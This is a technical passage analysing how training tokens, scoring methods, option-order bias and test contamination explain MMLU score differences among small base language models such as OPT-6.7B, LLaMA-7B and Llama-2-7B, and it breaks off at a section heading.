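BTLM-3B, built by Dey and colleagues, has 2.6 billion parameters and was trained on 627 billion tokens. It scored higher than three 7B models: Falcon-7B, Falcon-RW-7B and RedPajama-INCITE-7B. Its 0.4-point lead over RedPajama-INCITE-7B is noise. It led Falcon-7B by 1.9 points, but both models scored close to the 25% expected from random guessing. If a model can answer some questions and guesses at random on the rest, a score of s% means it can answer (s − 25)/75 of the questions. On that assumption, BTLM-3B could answer about 4% of the questions and Falcon-7B under 2%.

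The two 7B versions of OpenLLaMA were both trained on 1 trillion tokens, so token count doesn't explain the differences between their scores. Version 2 scored 10.4 points higher than version 1 on MMLU, which is as large as the gain from LLaMA-7B to Llama-2-7B. On HumanEval, a test of writing code, the score rose from 7.7% to 14.7%. But the averages for common sense and reading comprehension rose by only 1.9 and 0.5 points, and the average for world knowledge fell from 41.7% to 40.7%.

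A model trained on more tokens can score lower. Meta made CodeLlama-7B by continuing to train Llama-2-7B on about 0.5 trillion more tokens, mostly computer code. Its MMLU score under the leaderboard procedure is 12.7 points lower than Llama-2-7B's.

A very large increase in tokens can leave a model's MMLU score almost unchanged. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) compares a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model after 210 billion tokens with the released version, which processed 4 trillion, or 19 times as many. The released version scored higher on average over 16 benchmarks (45.8% against 43.0%) but slightly lower on MMLU (26.9% against 27.8%). Size alone does not explain the lack of improvement on MMLU, because Ruan and colleagues list a score of 39.4% for Qwen1.5-0.5B, a model half as large that processed 2.4 trillion tokens.

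### Where Llama 2's ten points came from

If doubling the tokens had simply given Llama-2-7B more knowledge, other knowledge tests should have improved too. The Llama 2 paper allows a comparison on several tests under one evaluation program:

| Test | LLaMA-7B | Llama-2-7B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, all subjects | 35.1 | 45.3 | +10.2 |
| MMLU, humanities | 34.0 | 42.9 | +8.9 |
| MMLU, STEM | 30.5 | 36.4 | +5.9 |
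| MMLU, social sciences | 38.3 | 51.2 | +12.9 |
| MMLU, other (mainly business and health) | 38.1 | 52.2 | +14.1 |
| HellaSwag | 76.1 | 77.2 | +1.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 47.6 | 45.9 | −1.7 |
| Natural Questions, five-shot | 22.0 | 25.7 | +3.7 |
| TriviaQA, five-shot | 70.4 | 72.1 | +1.7 |

In HellaSwag, the model picks the most sensible ending to a short description of an everyday scene. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions. Natural Questions uses questions people typed into Google, and TriviaQA uses questions from quiz leagues. For these two, the model has to write the answer instead of choosing from options.

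MMLU rose far more than any of the others. With the same correction for guessing as before, its score doubled from about 13% to 27%. The number of correct answers rose by about a sixth on Natural Questions and by about 2% on TriviaQA. The small drop on ARC-Challenge could be due to chance, because that test has far fewer questions than MMLU. MMLU also rose far more than the world-knowledge tests between the two versions of OpenLLaMA, which had the same token budget. This suggests that a good part of the 10-point MMLU gain came from something other than more factual knowledge, such as better handling of lettered multiple-choice questions. CommonsenseQA, another multiple-choice test, rose by 24 points.

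The gain was smallest in STEM, where many questions require a calculation as well as a fact. More pretraining text may help less there because the model has to choose a letter without first working through the calculation.

Under the leaderboard procedure, scores rose from OPT-6.7B to LLaMA-7B on HellaSwag (68.7% to 77.8%), ARC-Challenge (39.2% to 50.9%) and MMLU (24.6% to 35.7%). From LLaMA-7B to Llama-2-7B, under the same procedure, HellaSwag stayed at about 78%, ARC-Challenge rose by 2 percentage points and MMLU rose by 8.

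LLaMA-7B scores 56.3% on TriviaQA in the LLaMA paper and 70.4% in the Llama 2 paper. For the Llama 2 paper, Touvron and colleagues scored only the questions in the Wikipedia part of the dataset, so the two papers' TriviaQA scores can't be compared.

HellaSwag scores seem to improve much earlier in training than MMLU scores. While testing ways to save memory, Touvron and colleagues trained three 30-billion-parameter models for only 150 billion tokens each. The models scored about 75% on HellaSwag, close to LLaMA-7B's score after 1 trillion tokens, but between 26.5% and 28.0% on MMLU. The 34-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 62.6% on MMLU after 2 trillion tokens.

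LLaMA-65B scored 63.4% on MMLU, behind DeepMind's Chinchilla-70B (67.5%) and Google's PaLM-540B (69.3%), even though it did as well or better on most common-sense tests. In the LLaMA paper, Touvron and colleagues suggested that the gap may come from the kind of text used in training, since LLaMA's books and arXiv papers came to only 177 GB, while the rival models had trained on up to 2 TB of books. They added that this might also explain why DeepMind's Gopher beat GPT-3 by 16 points on MMLU while the two were about level on other benchmarks.

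The explanation that training on more books raises scores is plausible for large models but fits small ones badly. It was not tested by training a model with more books. PaLM-8B scored 25.4%, almost 10 points below LLaMA-7B. If Google trained it on the same mixture as PaLM-540B, a large supply of books was not enough to bring a small model's score clearly above chance.

### Regressions over many public models

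With dozens of public models, it is tempting to replace pairs of models with a regression, a statistical fit of scores against token counts and other properties. Ruan and colleagues did the most careful version of this. For each model they estimated training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in pretraining, as

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where N is the number of parameters and D is the token budget. They then combined scores on eight benchmarks, including MMLU, into a few summary measures of capability. Three measures captured about 97% of the variation between the 77 models, and the first of them, a weighted average of all the benchmarks, captured nearly 80%. Their central finding is that within a family of models, such as the three sizes of Llama 2, capability S rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

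$$S_m \approx \theta_f \log(C_m) + \nu_f$$

For model m in family f, θ describes how quickly capability rises with compute in that family, and ν is the family's starting level. For the first measure, the fit had an R² above 0.9, meaning that it accounted for more than 90% of the variation. But each family has its own θ and ν, and when Ruan and colleagues predicted new abilities across families from compute alone, the predictions were much worse than those based on benchmark scores. To put all the models on one scale, they calculated the compute a Llama 2 model would need to match each one.

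All OPT models processed the same number of tokens, as did all Llama 2 models, so the variation in compute within each family comes entirely from model size. The straight lines therefore show the effect of making a model larger and contain almost no information about training a 7B model for longer. For the same reason, counting OPT's tokens as 180 billion moved every OPT model by the same distance and changed only ν in the OPT line.

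The collection includes fourteen general-purpose models with 6 to 8 billion parameters and known pretraining token counts, from OPT-6.7B to Llama 3 8B. Comparing them holds size roughly constant. A straight line fitted to their MMLU scores against the logarithm of token count, with OPT at 300 billion, rises 9.1 points per doubling and has an R² of 0.82. Token count seems to explain the scores less well than that R² suggests, because the line typically misses by about 8 points. Falcon-7B is 16 points below it, and Yi-6B is 11 points above. Adding CodeLlama-7B lowers R² to 0.74.

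The larger problem is that developers raised their token budgets in the same years that they improved their text filtering and training recipes. Any of these changes would produce a rising line, and fourteen models are too few to separate their effects. The line is also fitted to five or six models that score at chance level, where the true relationship is flat.

Token count is not a significant predictor in every regression. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) tested 41 open-weight models on whether they expect a character in a story to act on an outdated belief. A regression on the logarithm of parameters, the logarithm of tokens, and whether the model had instruction tuning gave an R² of 0.44. Only parameters had a statistically significant effect, about 8 percentage points for a tenfold increase. Tokens may still matter, since a sample of 41 mixed models could easily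 miss a moderate effect, and the task is very different from MMLU.

*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) avoids mixing families by using only Pythia models, which EleutherAI trained in many sizes with saved checkpoints. Treating parameters and tokens separately fitted the known results more closely than using total compute, but it did not significantly improve predictions for the model trained with the most compute, the 12-billion-parameter Pythia after 300 billion tokens.

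Adding fine-tuned models to a regression makes the sample look larger without adding much information. Xie and colleagues analysed the MMLU answers of 4,272 models from Hugging Face's leaderboard. Only about 2% came from major developers' official accounts. The rest were community versions, such as instruction-tuned or merged models, derived from a fairly small set of base models. Half of the models with recorded sizes were in the 7B class.

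All fine-tunes of Llama-2-7B share the same pretraining text, the same 2-trillion-token budget and most of the same strengths and weaknesses. A hundred of them tell us a lot about fine-tuning and almost nothing new about pretraining. Statisticians estimate the effective sample size for groups like this as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where n is the number of models, m is the number in each group and ρ is how strongly scores within a group resemble each other. Suppose 1,000 leaderboard models came from 10 base models, with 100 fine-tunes each and ρ = 0.9. The effective sample would be about 11. A regression that treated them as 1,000 independent models would report errors roughly nine times too small.

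Prediction studies face a related problem. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) predicts the benchmark scores of 996 leaderboard models from the probabilities each model assigns to a set of texts. It divides the models into five groups and predicts the scores in each group with a regression fitted to the other four. If fine-tunes of one base model end up in different groups, some of the regression's accuracy can come from identifying the base model. The predictions would still be useful for estimating a missing score, but they would not show why one base model scores higher than another.

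### Small base models since Llama 2

Llama 3 8B, which Meta released in April 2024, extended the trend furthest. It scored 66.5%, 22.7 points above Llama-2-7B on the leaderboard procedure, after training on 7.5 times as many tokens, a gain of 7.8 points per doubling. *Llama 3* (2024), from Nathan Lambert's AI newsletter Interconnects, quotes Meta's statement that both the 8B and 70B models "continued to improve log-linearly" up to 15 trillion tokens. That means each doubling kept adding about the same amount, even though the 8B model had trained on far more than the roughly 200 billion tokens that would use its training compute most efficiently.

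Llama 3 differed from Llama 2 in more than its token count. Lambert lists a new tokenizer with 128,000 entries, which splits text into fewer tokens, and training data with four times as much code. He also lists a filter that Meta trained with Llama 2's help to select high-quality text. Gemma-7B, trained on 6 trillion tokens, and Yi-6B, trained on 3 trillion, scored within about 2.5 points of Llama 3 8B.

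*Olmo 3* (2025), a paper on models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), has the most useful recent comparison. It compares twelve base models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on the same set of tests. It reports MMLU scores for four subject groups but no overall score, so the last column below is a plain average of the four. For Llama-2-7B, this average is 45.7%, close to the official score of 45.3%. "Fully open" means the developer also published the training data.

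| Model | Developer | Fully open | STEM | Humanities | Social sciences | Other | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Alibaba | No | 76.7 | 78.6 | 84.8 | 76.8 | 79.2 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | Nvidia | No | 71.1 | 78.0 | 82.2 | 73.8 | 76.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Alibaba | No | 67.6 | 76.2 | 83.0 | 74.4 | 75.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Google | No | 62.8 | 74.5 | 82.9 | 74.2 | 73.6 |
| MiMo 7B | Xiaomi | No | 63.5 | 73.6 | 80.8 | 72.7 | 72.7 |
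| Marin 8B | Stanford-led project | Yes | 58.1 | 71.4 | 77.4 | 68.3 | 68.8 |
| Olmo 3 7B | Ai2 | Yes | 59.7 | 68.9 | 75.0 | 66.9 | 67.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta | No | 55.7 | 70.1 | 75.5 | 69.1 | 67.6 |
| Apertus 8B | Swiss universities | Yes | 52.4 | 67.8 | 74.7 | 66.1 | 65.3 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | IBM | No | 55.6 | 67.6 | 71.8 | 64.5 | 64.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Ai2 | Yes | 53.2 | 67.9 | 73.1 | 65.2 | 64.9 |
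| Gaperon 8B | French researchers | Yes | 43.1 | 59.5 | 60.8 | 57.2 | 55.2 |

Every model in the table scores well above Llama-2-7B. Eleven of the twelve lead it by more in the humanities than in STEM, where Llama 2 improved least on LLaMA. The exception is Qwen3 8B, which scores 76.7% in STEM. That is 40 points above Llama-2-7B, the largest lead in any group.

Olmo 3 7B made one pass through 5.9 trillion tokens and has the same average score as Llama 3.1 8B, an update of a model that Meta trained on 15 trillion. Ai2 followed the main run with 100 billion tokens of what it calls midtraining, a mix of its best pretraining text, maths and code problems, general-knowledge questions and instructions. This stage was under 2% of the total, but its text resembles benchmark questions much more closely than ordinary web pages do. A small part of a recent model's token count can therefore have a disproportionately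 large effect on its MMLU score. Older models like LLaMA-7B had no comparable stage.

Developers now rely less on MMLU to describe small models. In September 2026, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI, 2026) released K2 Horizon, six fully open models with 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters. The highlights on Hugging Face's page for the 7B version, *K2 Horizon 7B GGUF*, mention agentic, coding, long-context and reasoning benchmarks. The developers also released intermediate training checkpoints, which let outsiders follow one model as its token count grows.

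## How the format and scoring of MMLU change the comparison

In mid-2023, LLaMA-65B had two MMLU scores, 63.7% and 48.8%, because different programs had scored it on the same questions. The scoring method matters just as much for small base models, and can move a 7B model from near chance to about 40%. OPT-6.7B's score of 24.6% therefore doesn't show that the model knew nothing, and only part of Llama-2-7B's lead over it reflects greater knowledge.

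### Three programs for one exam

The lower score appeared on the Open LLM Leaderboard and surprised users who knew the higher one from Meta's LLaMA paper. To find the cause, Hugging Face scored eight models with three evaluation programs: the original by the Berkeley team behind MMLU, which Meta adapted for LLaMA; Stanford University's HELM; and Harness, by the non-profit lab EleutherAI. Harness produced the leaderboard's scores.

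All three programs used the five-shot layout described earlier, with small differences in wording. HELM and Harness put "Question:" before each question. Harness also put "Choices:" above the options and left out the line naming the subject.

The programs differed much more in how they turned the model's output into a mark:

- The original program uses letter scoring, which ignores every token except the four letters, even if the model found another one more likely.
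- HELM takes the most likely next token from the whole vocabulary and marks the answer correct only if that token is the right letter. In Hugging Face's example, the model's top choice is the word "Zygote", so it gets no mark even though the right letter leads the other three.
- Harness, in its January 2023 version, computed the probability of each complete option, with the letter and the text together, such as "C. The second pharyngeal arch". It added up the logarithms of the token probabilities, with the option of dividing by the number of tokens, and took the highest total.

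| Model | Original | HELM | Harness (January 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-33B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0 | 47.1 | 37.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| RedPajama-INCITE-7B | 26.9 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

The original program and HELM gave similar scores. Harness gave the strong models lower scores and the weak ones higher scores, which halved the range from 38 points to 19. It also moved Falcon-40B ahead of LLaMA-65B and erased LLaMA-7B's lead of almost 10 points over Falcon-7B.

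The small differences in wording probably contributed little to this. In *When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues, 2024), removing the subject name from the prompt changed Llama-2-7B's score without solved examples from 41.81% to 41.80%.

Scoring whole options can lower a strong model's score because the options are already in the prompt. Once the model has produced a letter, it can copy the rest with near certainty, so the remaining tokens add little information about its choice. For example, a model might give C 50% and D 20%, where option C is 5 tokens long and option D is 20. If the program divides each log-probability by the option's length, C scores ln(0.5)/5 = −0.14 and D scores ln(0.2)/20 = −0.08, so the program picks D even though the model preferred C.

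These results may also explain the 8.6-point gap between GPT-NeoX-20B's two published scores. The higher score, from the LLaMA paper, is close to the model's old Harness score, and the lower one is close to its score under the original program. The LLaMA paper's figure therefore probably came from an evaluation similar to the old Harness.

EleutherAI's contributors then rewrote Harness to match the original program, and Hugging Face began rescoring the leaderboard. OPT-6.7B's 24.6% is similar to other weak models' scores under letter scoring. Evaluators who use letter scoring get fairly similar results for Llama-2-7B. In *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), Mai and Liang reran the benchmark and got 45.8%, half a point above Meta's figure, though their scores for some other models differed from the developers' by up to 5 points.

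### One question scored both ways

In *OLMES*, a proposed standard for testing base models, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) use a school science question to show the two main methods. It asks what Earth's core is mostly made of, and the options are basalt, iron, magma and quartz. The probabilities below are invented.

Suppose a weak base model, under letter scoring, assigns probabilities of 22% to A (basalt), 19% to B (iron), 20% to C (magma) and 17% to D (quartz). The program picks basalt because it has the highest probability, and marks the answer wrong.

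In answer-text scoring, the prompt contains only the question and the word "Answer:". The program adds each answer in turn and records the probability the model assigns to it. Suppose the model gives "iron" 6%, "magma" 3%, "basalt" 0.4% and "quartz" 0.2%. The program picks iron, so the same model now gets the question right.

Answer-text scoring has a complication, because long answers are usually less probable than short ones. Each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one. For MMLU, Gu and colleagues correct for this by dividing the logarithm of the probability by the answer's length in characters, including the space before it:

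$$\text{score}(a) = \frac{\ln P(a \mid q)}{\text{characters in } a}$$

Here q is the question and a is the answer. Iron scores ln(0.06)/5 = −0.56 and magma scores ln(0.03)/6 = −0.58, so iron still has the higher score. If the model had given magma a probability of 4%, magma would have scored −0.54 and the program would have picked it, even though the model gave iron a higher probability.

Another correction divides the probability of an answer after the question by its probability after the word "Answer:" alone, so that answers aren't penalized for unusual wording. The choice of correction makes only a small difference to Llama-2-7B's answer-text score on MMLU, which is 42.0% with no correction, 43.9% with the per-token correction, 44.4% with the per-character one and 44.8% with the one for unusual wording.

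Answer-text scoring handles answers such as "none of the above" badly, because the model never sees the other options. It also becomes less informative as models improve. Llama 3 70B scores 79.8% on MMLU with letters but only 60.7% on answer text. Because letter scoring underrates weak models and answer-text scoring underrates strong ones, Gu and colleagues run both and keep the higher score.

### Knowing an answer but missing its letter

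To answer with a letter, a model has to work out which option is right and then produce the label attached to it. Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, call the ability to do the second step symbol binding. They measured it by asking each question with its options in different orders and checking how often the model chose the same answer. Four options have 24 possible orders. A model that always answers "A" picks each option in 6 of them, so its consistency is 25%. A model with good symbol binding keeps choosing the same answer wherever it appears, even if that answer is wrong.

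*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) separates knowing an answer from matching it to its letter, using a task that requires no knowledge. The prompt states that corn is yellow, asks what color corn is, and lists four colors with letters. Every model tested produced the right color when the prompt left out the options. Some still failed to give the right letter when it included them, so the format must have caused those errors. Many others were nearly perfect on the colors but much weaker on MMLU, so their MMLU errors came mostly from the questions rather than the format.

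They also looked for the layer at which a model selects an answer letter. They took questions that Olmo 7B Instruct answered correctly both when the right option was A and when it was B. While the model processed the A version, they replaced its internal state at the last token with the state from the B version, one layer at a time. Replacing the state at layer 24 of 32 switched the answer, while replacing it at earlier layers did not.

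*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) suggests that models choose an option before they find its letter. The researchers trained simple classifiers to read a model's choice from its internal numbers. Just after the last option, the classifiers could predict which option the model would choose. When the researchers reassigned the letters without moving the options, the classifiers could still identify the chosen option at that point but not its new letter. The classifiers could read the letter only later, in the part of the prompt that introduces the answer.

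A weak base model might choose an option but fail to match it to its letter, and so score at chance despite having some knowledge. Wong and colleagues studied Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which can do both steps, so their results don't test this idea directly.

LLaMA's tokenizer adds a small obstacle because it encodes an "A" at the start of a line and an "A" after a space as different tokens. In the original MMLU prompt, each option's letter starts a new line, but the answer comes after "Answer:" and a space, so the model has to connect two tokens for the same letter. Gu and colleagues avoid this by putting a space before each option's letter.

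### Small models scored on answer text

Gu and colleagues scored 15 base models both ways with five solved examples. They tested Llama-2-7B but not OPT-6.7B or LLaMA-7B. The table shows their results for six models whose token counts appear in the earlier comparison. CommonsenseQA questions have five options, so random guessing scores about 20%.

| Model | Tokens (trillions) | MMLU, letters | MMLU, answer text | CommonsenseQA, letters | CommonsenseQA, answer text |
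|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.3 | 25.4 | 37.7 | 20.5 | 62.1 |
| RedPajama-INCITE-7B | 1.0 | 29.0 | 40.1 | 19.7 | 69.2 |
| MPT-7B | 1.0 | 30.0 | 40.6 | 20.9 | 70.9 |
| Falcon-7B | 1.5 | 28.0 | 42.1 | 20.2 | 73.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | 2.0 | 46.2 | 44.4 | 59.2 | 74.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.0 | 66.6 | 51.1 | 73.9 | 69.9 |

Llama-2-7B leads Falcon-7B on MMLU by 18 points under letter scoring and by 2.3 points under answer-text scoring. *OLMES* keeps the better result for each model, so its main table lists Llama-2-7B by its letter score of 46.2% and the four models above it by their answer-text scores. Gu and colleagues weight the 57 subjects equally. Weighting every question equally instead gives Llama-2-7B a letter score of 45.5%, almost the same as Meta's figure.

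In this table, the answer-text scores on MMLU rise steadily with the number of training tokens. They gain 2.4 points per doubling of tokens from Pythia-6.9B to Llama-2-7B, and 2.3 from Llama-2-7B to Llama 3 8B. With answer-letter scoring, the gains are 7.6 and 7.0 points. The steadier relationship is partly luck, since OLMo-7B, which Ai2 trained on about 2.5 trillion tokens, scored only 40.5% on answer text. Still, with answer-text scoring, Falcon-7B no longer appears to have learned almost nothing from 1.5 trillion tokens.

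A developer can also raise the letter score without raising the answer-text score much. Ai2's first version of OLMo-7B scored 28.3% with letters and 40.5% with answer text. The April 2024 version scored 54.4% with letters and 42.4% with answer text. Most of the 26-point gain with letters therefore came from handling the format or using the listed options better, not from recalling more answers unaided.

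Gu and colleagues found that the newer OLMo's letter score stayed at chance until about 400 billion training tokens, then rose and eventually passed its answer-text score, which levelled off. OPT-6.7B stopped training at 300 billion tokens, so it may not have reached this stage. But models don't all learn the format after the same number of tokens. Falcon-7B still scored 28.0% with letters after 1.5 trillion, while the much smaller StableLM2-1.6B scored 40.4%.

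### The same pattern on CommonsenseQA

CommonsenseQA asks everyday questions, such as where someone might go to find other people. In Meta's tests for the Llama 2 paper, Falcon-7B scored 20.8%, MPT-7B 21.3%, LLaMA-7B 33.6% and Llama-2-7B 57.8%. These scores make it look as if Falcon-7B and MPT-7B had no common sense and Llama-2-7B had a lot.

Meta's figures for Falcon-7B, MPT-7B and Llama-2-7B are all within 1.5 points of Gu and colleagues' letter scores, so Meta almost certainly scored letters too. When scored on answer text, Falcon-7B got 73.4% and MPT-7B 70.9%, close to Llama-2-7B's 74.2%. The models were nearly equally able to recognise a sensible answer, but only Llama-2-7B could regularly match that answer to its letter.

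This also helps explain why Llama-2-7B's gains over LLaMA-7B were uneven. Scores rose substantially on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, which Meta scored by letter, but barely moved on HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge, which Meta scored by answer text. LLaMA-7B's 33.6% on CommonsenseQA is well above chance but far below what similar models get when scored by answer text, which suggests that it had only partly learned the letter format.

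### Option order

Llama-2-7B had not fully learned the format either. Alzahrani and colleagues measured 45.88% on MMLU in the usual five-shot setting and 41.81% with no solved examples. They then repeated the test without examples four times, moving the right answer to the same position in every question:

| Position of the right answer | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 66.4 | 52.2 |
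| B | 30.4 | 61.0 |
| C | 36.3 | 63.8 |
| D | 23.4 | 60.4 |

A model that reliably matched the options to their letters would score nearly the same in every row. Llama-2-7B strongly favored A and scored below chance when the answer was D. Mistral-7B, a similarly sized model from the French company Mistral, also favored some letters, but its scores varied by 12 points, compared with 43 for Llama-2-7B.

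Other changes to the options also lowered Llama-2-7B's score, again with no solved examples. Shuffling them cut it to 32.1%, a drop of 9.7 points, while none of the other ten models lost more than 4 points. Some loss is unavoidable because shuffling spoils options such as "All of the above". Replacing the letters with the symbols $, &, # and @ cut the score to 26.2%, almost to chance. Switching to answer-text scoring lowered it by only one point, the smallest loss of any model in the study.

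Solved examples help, but they don't remove the preference for certain answer letters. To measure it, Alzahrani and colleagues calculate the model's recall for each letter, which is the share of questions it gets right when that letter is the correct answer, and take the standard deviation of the four recalls. With five examples, the standard deviation was 8.9 points for Llama-2-7B and 1.6 for Mistral-7B.

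The examples can also lower the model's score. When the right answer in all five was A, Llama-2-7B scored 22.0% on a set of three subjects, about 11 points below its normal 33.3% on the same subjects. The paper instead compares the 22.0% with the model's 45.88% on all 57 subjects, which makes the loss look like 24 points.

### Popular wrong answers and errors in the answer key

A model can also prefer an answer option because that option is famous. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) wrote questions whose wrong answers varied in fame, measured by Wikipedia page views. They tested 22 open-weight models, including Llama-2-7B and Falcon-7B. When all three wrong options were more famous than the right one, the correlation between being correct and choosing a famous option was −0.87 for Llama-2-7B.

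That number overstates the problem. In those questions the right answer is always the least famous option, so every wrong answer is a more famous one. The effect on accuracy is smaller. Llama 3 8B scored 44.9% with randomly chosen wrong options and 45.5% with famous ones.

Abdallah and colleagues first asked five newer models questions without showing them any options. They then took the questions each model had answered correctly and asked them again as multiple choice, with famous wrong options. The models picked the right letter only 52% of the time. Even models much newer than Llama 2 can therefore answer a question correctly when asked directly and miss the same answer in a lettered list.

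Errors in MMLU's answer key affect the comparison less. For some questions the key marks a wrong answer as correct, so a model that knows the right answer loses marks. If this were true of 5% of the questions and Llama-2-7B got none of them, its score on the other 95% would be 45.3/0.95, or 47.7%, so the errors would be lowering its score by 2.4 points. A model that guesses scores about 25% even if the key has errors. The errors would therefore make the gap between OPT-6.7B and Llama-2-7B look slightly smaller than it is, and they can't explain the gap.

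### How much of the gap is knowledge

Gu and colleagues didn't score OPT-6.7B or LLaMA-7B on answer text, so separating the effects of knowledge and format requires using similar models as substitutes. Pythia-6.9B has the same token budget as OPT-6.7B, and MPT-7B and RedPajama-INCITE-7B have the same budget as LLaMA-7B. RedPajama-INCITE-7B is the closest match for LLaMA-7B because its developers built its corpus to imitate LLaMA's published mixture.

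| Comparison | Gap with letters | Gap on answer text, from similar models |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B to LLaMA-7B | 10.5 | 2.4 to 2.9 |
| LLaMA-7B to Llama-2-7B | 10.2 | 3.8 to 4.3 |
| OPT-6.7B to Llama-2-7B | 20.7 | 6.7 |

On this estimate, about a third of the gap between OPT-6.7B and Llama-2-7B reflects a difference in knowledge that shows up without lettered options, and the other two-thirds comes from the format.

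Knowledge may account for a larger share of the gap, as much as half, for two reasons. EleutherAI trained Pythia on the whole Pile, including the scientific and legal text that Meta left out of OPT's corpus, so OPT-6.7B might score below 37.7% on answer text. Answer-text scoring also misses some of what better models know, because some questions make sense only when the options are shown.

The split of the knowledge gain between the two steps is less certain than the total. In Meta's tests, LLaMA-7B scored 47.6% on ARC-Challenge and MPT-7B scored 42.6%, and Meta scored that test by answer text. LLaMA-7B may therefore have stored more knowledge than the models standing in for it here. In that case, more of the knowledge gain came between OPT and LLaMA, and even less of Llama 2's ten-point gain on MMLU came from added knowledge.

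The earlier correction for guessing estimates the share of questions a model answers correctly without guessing. With scoring by answer letter, that share seems to be zero for OPT-6.7B and about 27% for Llama-2-7B. With scoring by answer text, it seems to be about 17% for Pythia-6.9B and about 26% for Llama-2-7B.

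## Test questions found in the training data

Llama-2-7B may also score higher on MMLU than LLaMA-7B because its training data contained some of the questions, a problem called contamination. Hendrycks and colleagues took the questions from free online sources, so a model trained on more web text is more likely to have seen them. Contamination probably accounts for one or two points of the ten-point gap, and for less than five even in a worst-case calculation.

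### Why larger and later corpora contain more of MMLU

Suppose a practice question appears on k web pages, and a corpus includes each page with probability q. The chance that the corpus contains at least one copy is

$$1-(1-q)^k$$

If a question has three copies online, a corpus that covers a tenth of the web has a 27% chance of containing it, and one that covers a fifth has a 49% chance. More copies are online by the time later corpora are collected, because people repost exam questions and upload the benchmark itself.

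Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, searched several corpora for 1,000 MMLU questions. They cut each question into overlapping strings of 50 characters and called it dirty if at least 80% of the strings appeared somewhere in the corpus. The dirty rate was 13.2% in the Pile (1.3 TB of text from 2020 and earlier) and 27.7% in DCLM-baseline (17 TB of web text up to 2022). Two web crawls from early 2025, of 8 and 9 TB, had rates of only 9.0% and 13.5%, so size isn't the only factor. Xu and colleagues suggest that DCLM-baseline has more matches because it is a high-quality selection from many years of crawls.

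A match doesn't always include the answer. Across the 24 benchmarks that Xu and colleagues checked, 72.5% of the dirty questions in the Pile appeared with the correct answer in the benchmark's own format, and 18.1% appeared without the answer. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports that MMLU matches were most common in FineWeb-Edu, a web corpus filtered for educational text, and were overlaps with source passages, not leaked answers.

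OPT's corpus included eight of the Pile's 22 parts, so it may have contained some MMLU questions too. But OPT-6.7B scored at chance level, so any such questions can't have helped it much.

### How researchers find matches

The usual method looks for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. For GPT-3, OpenAI flagged a test question if it shared even one long n-gram, generally of 13 words, with the training text. This leaves very few contaminated questions unflagged, but it also flags many questions that only share a common phrase or quote a public document. Google required more overlap for PaLM, flagging a question only if at least 70% of its 8-word runs appeared in the training data.

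For Llama 2, Touvron and colleagues instead measured how much of each question appeared in the training data. They formatted each question as the model would see it in the test, converted it to tokens, and searched the training data for matching runs of more than 10 tokens. A run could differ from the training text in up to four positions, but not in its first 10 tokens. A question's contamination is the percentage of its tokens in matched runs.

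A question can score highly on this measure even if its pieces come from unrelated pages and the model never saw the whole question. Touvron and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with minimum run lengths of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 tokens, and reported the longest at which contamination still seemed to raise the score. For MMLU this was 50 tokens. A question shorter than 50 tokens can't contain a run that long, so it counts as clean even if the training data included it word for word.

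### The Llama 2 audit

Touvron and colleagues divided the questions in two ways. "Clean" questions have under 20% contamination, and the rest are "not clean". "Dirty" questions have at least 80%, and the rest are "not dirty". The question with 75% contamination is therefore both "not clean" and "not dirty".

They then compared the model's score on each subset with its score on all the questions:

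$$Z = \frac{\text{subset score} - \text{overall score}}{\text{standard error for a subset of that size}}$$

Llama-2-7B scored 14 points higher on the 520 dirty humanities questions than on the humanities as a whole. The standard error for those questions is about 2.2 points, so Z is about 6.5. Touvron and colleagues counted a benchmark as affected by contamination only if Z was above 2 or below −2 for all four subsets.

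| Subset | Contamination | Humanities questions | Llama-2-7B score | Z | All MMLU questions | Llama 2 70B score | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Under 20% | 3,996 | 40.8 | −2.75 | 11,862 | 68.0 | −2.00 |
| Not clean | 20% or more | 709 | 54.9 | 6.50 | 2,180 | 73.5 | 4.64 |
| Not dirty | Under 80% | 4,185 | 41.1 | −2.25 | 12,506 | 67.7 | −2.75 |
| Dirty | 80% or more | 520 | 56.9 | 6.49 | 1,536 | 78.2 | 7.87 |
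| All questions | | 4,705 | 42.9 | | 14,042 | 68.9 | |

The audit found an effect on two benchmarks, MMLU's humanities section and HellaSwag. For the 70B model, the effect on the humanities section was large enough to show up in the overall MMLU result. Touvron and colleagues don't list an overall MMLU result for the 7B model, which suggests that it didn't pass the four-part test.

The four conditions amount to only two comparisons, because a model that scores below its average on the clean questions must score above it on the rest. The same pattern would appear if the matched questions were easier, for example because widely copied questions tend to test familiar facts.

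### How much of the ten-point gain it could explain

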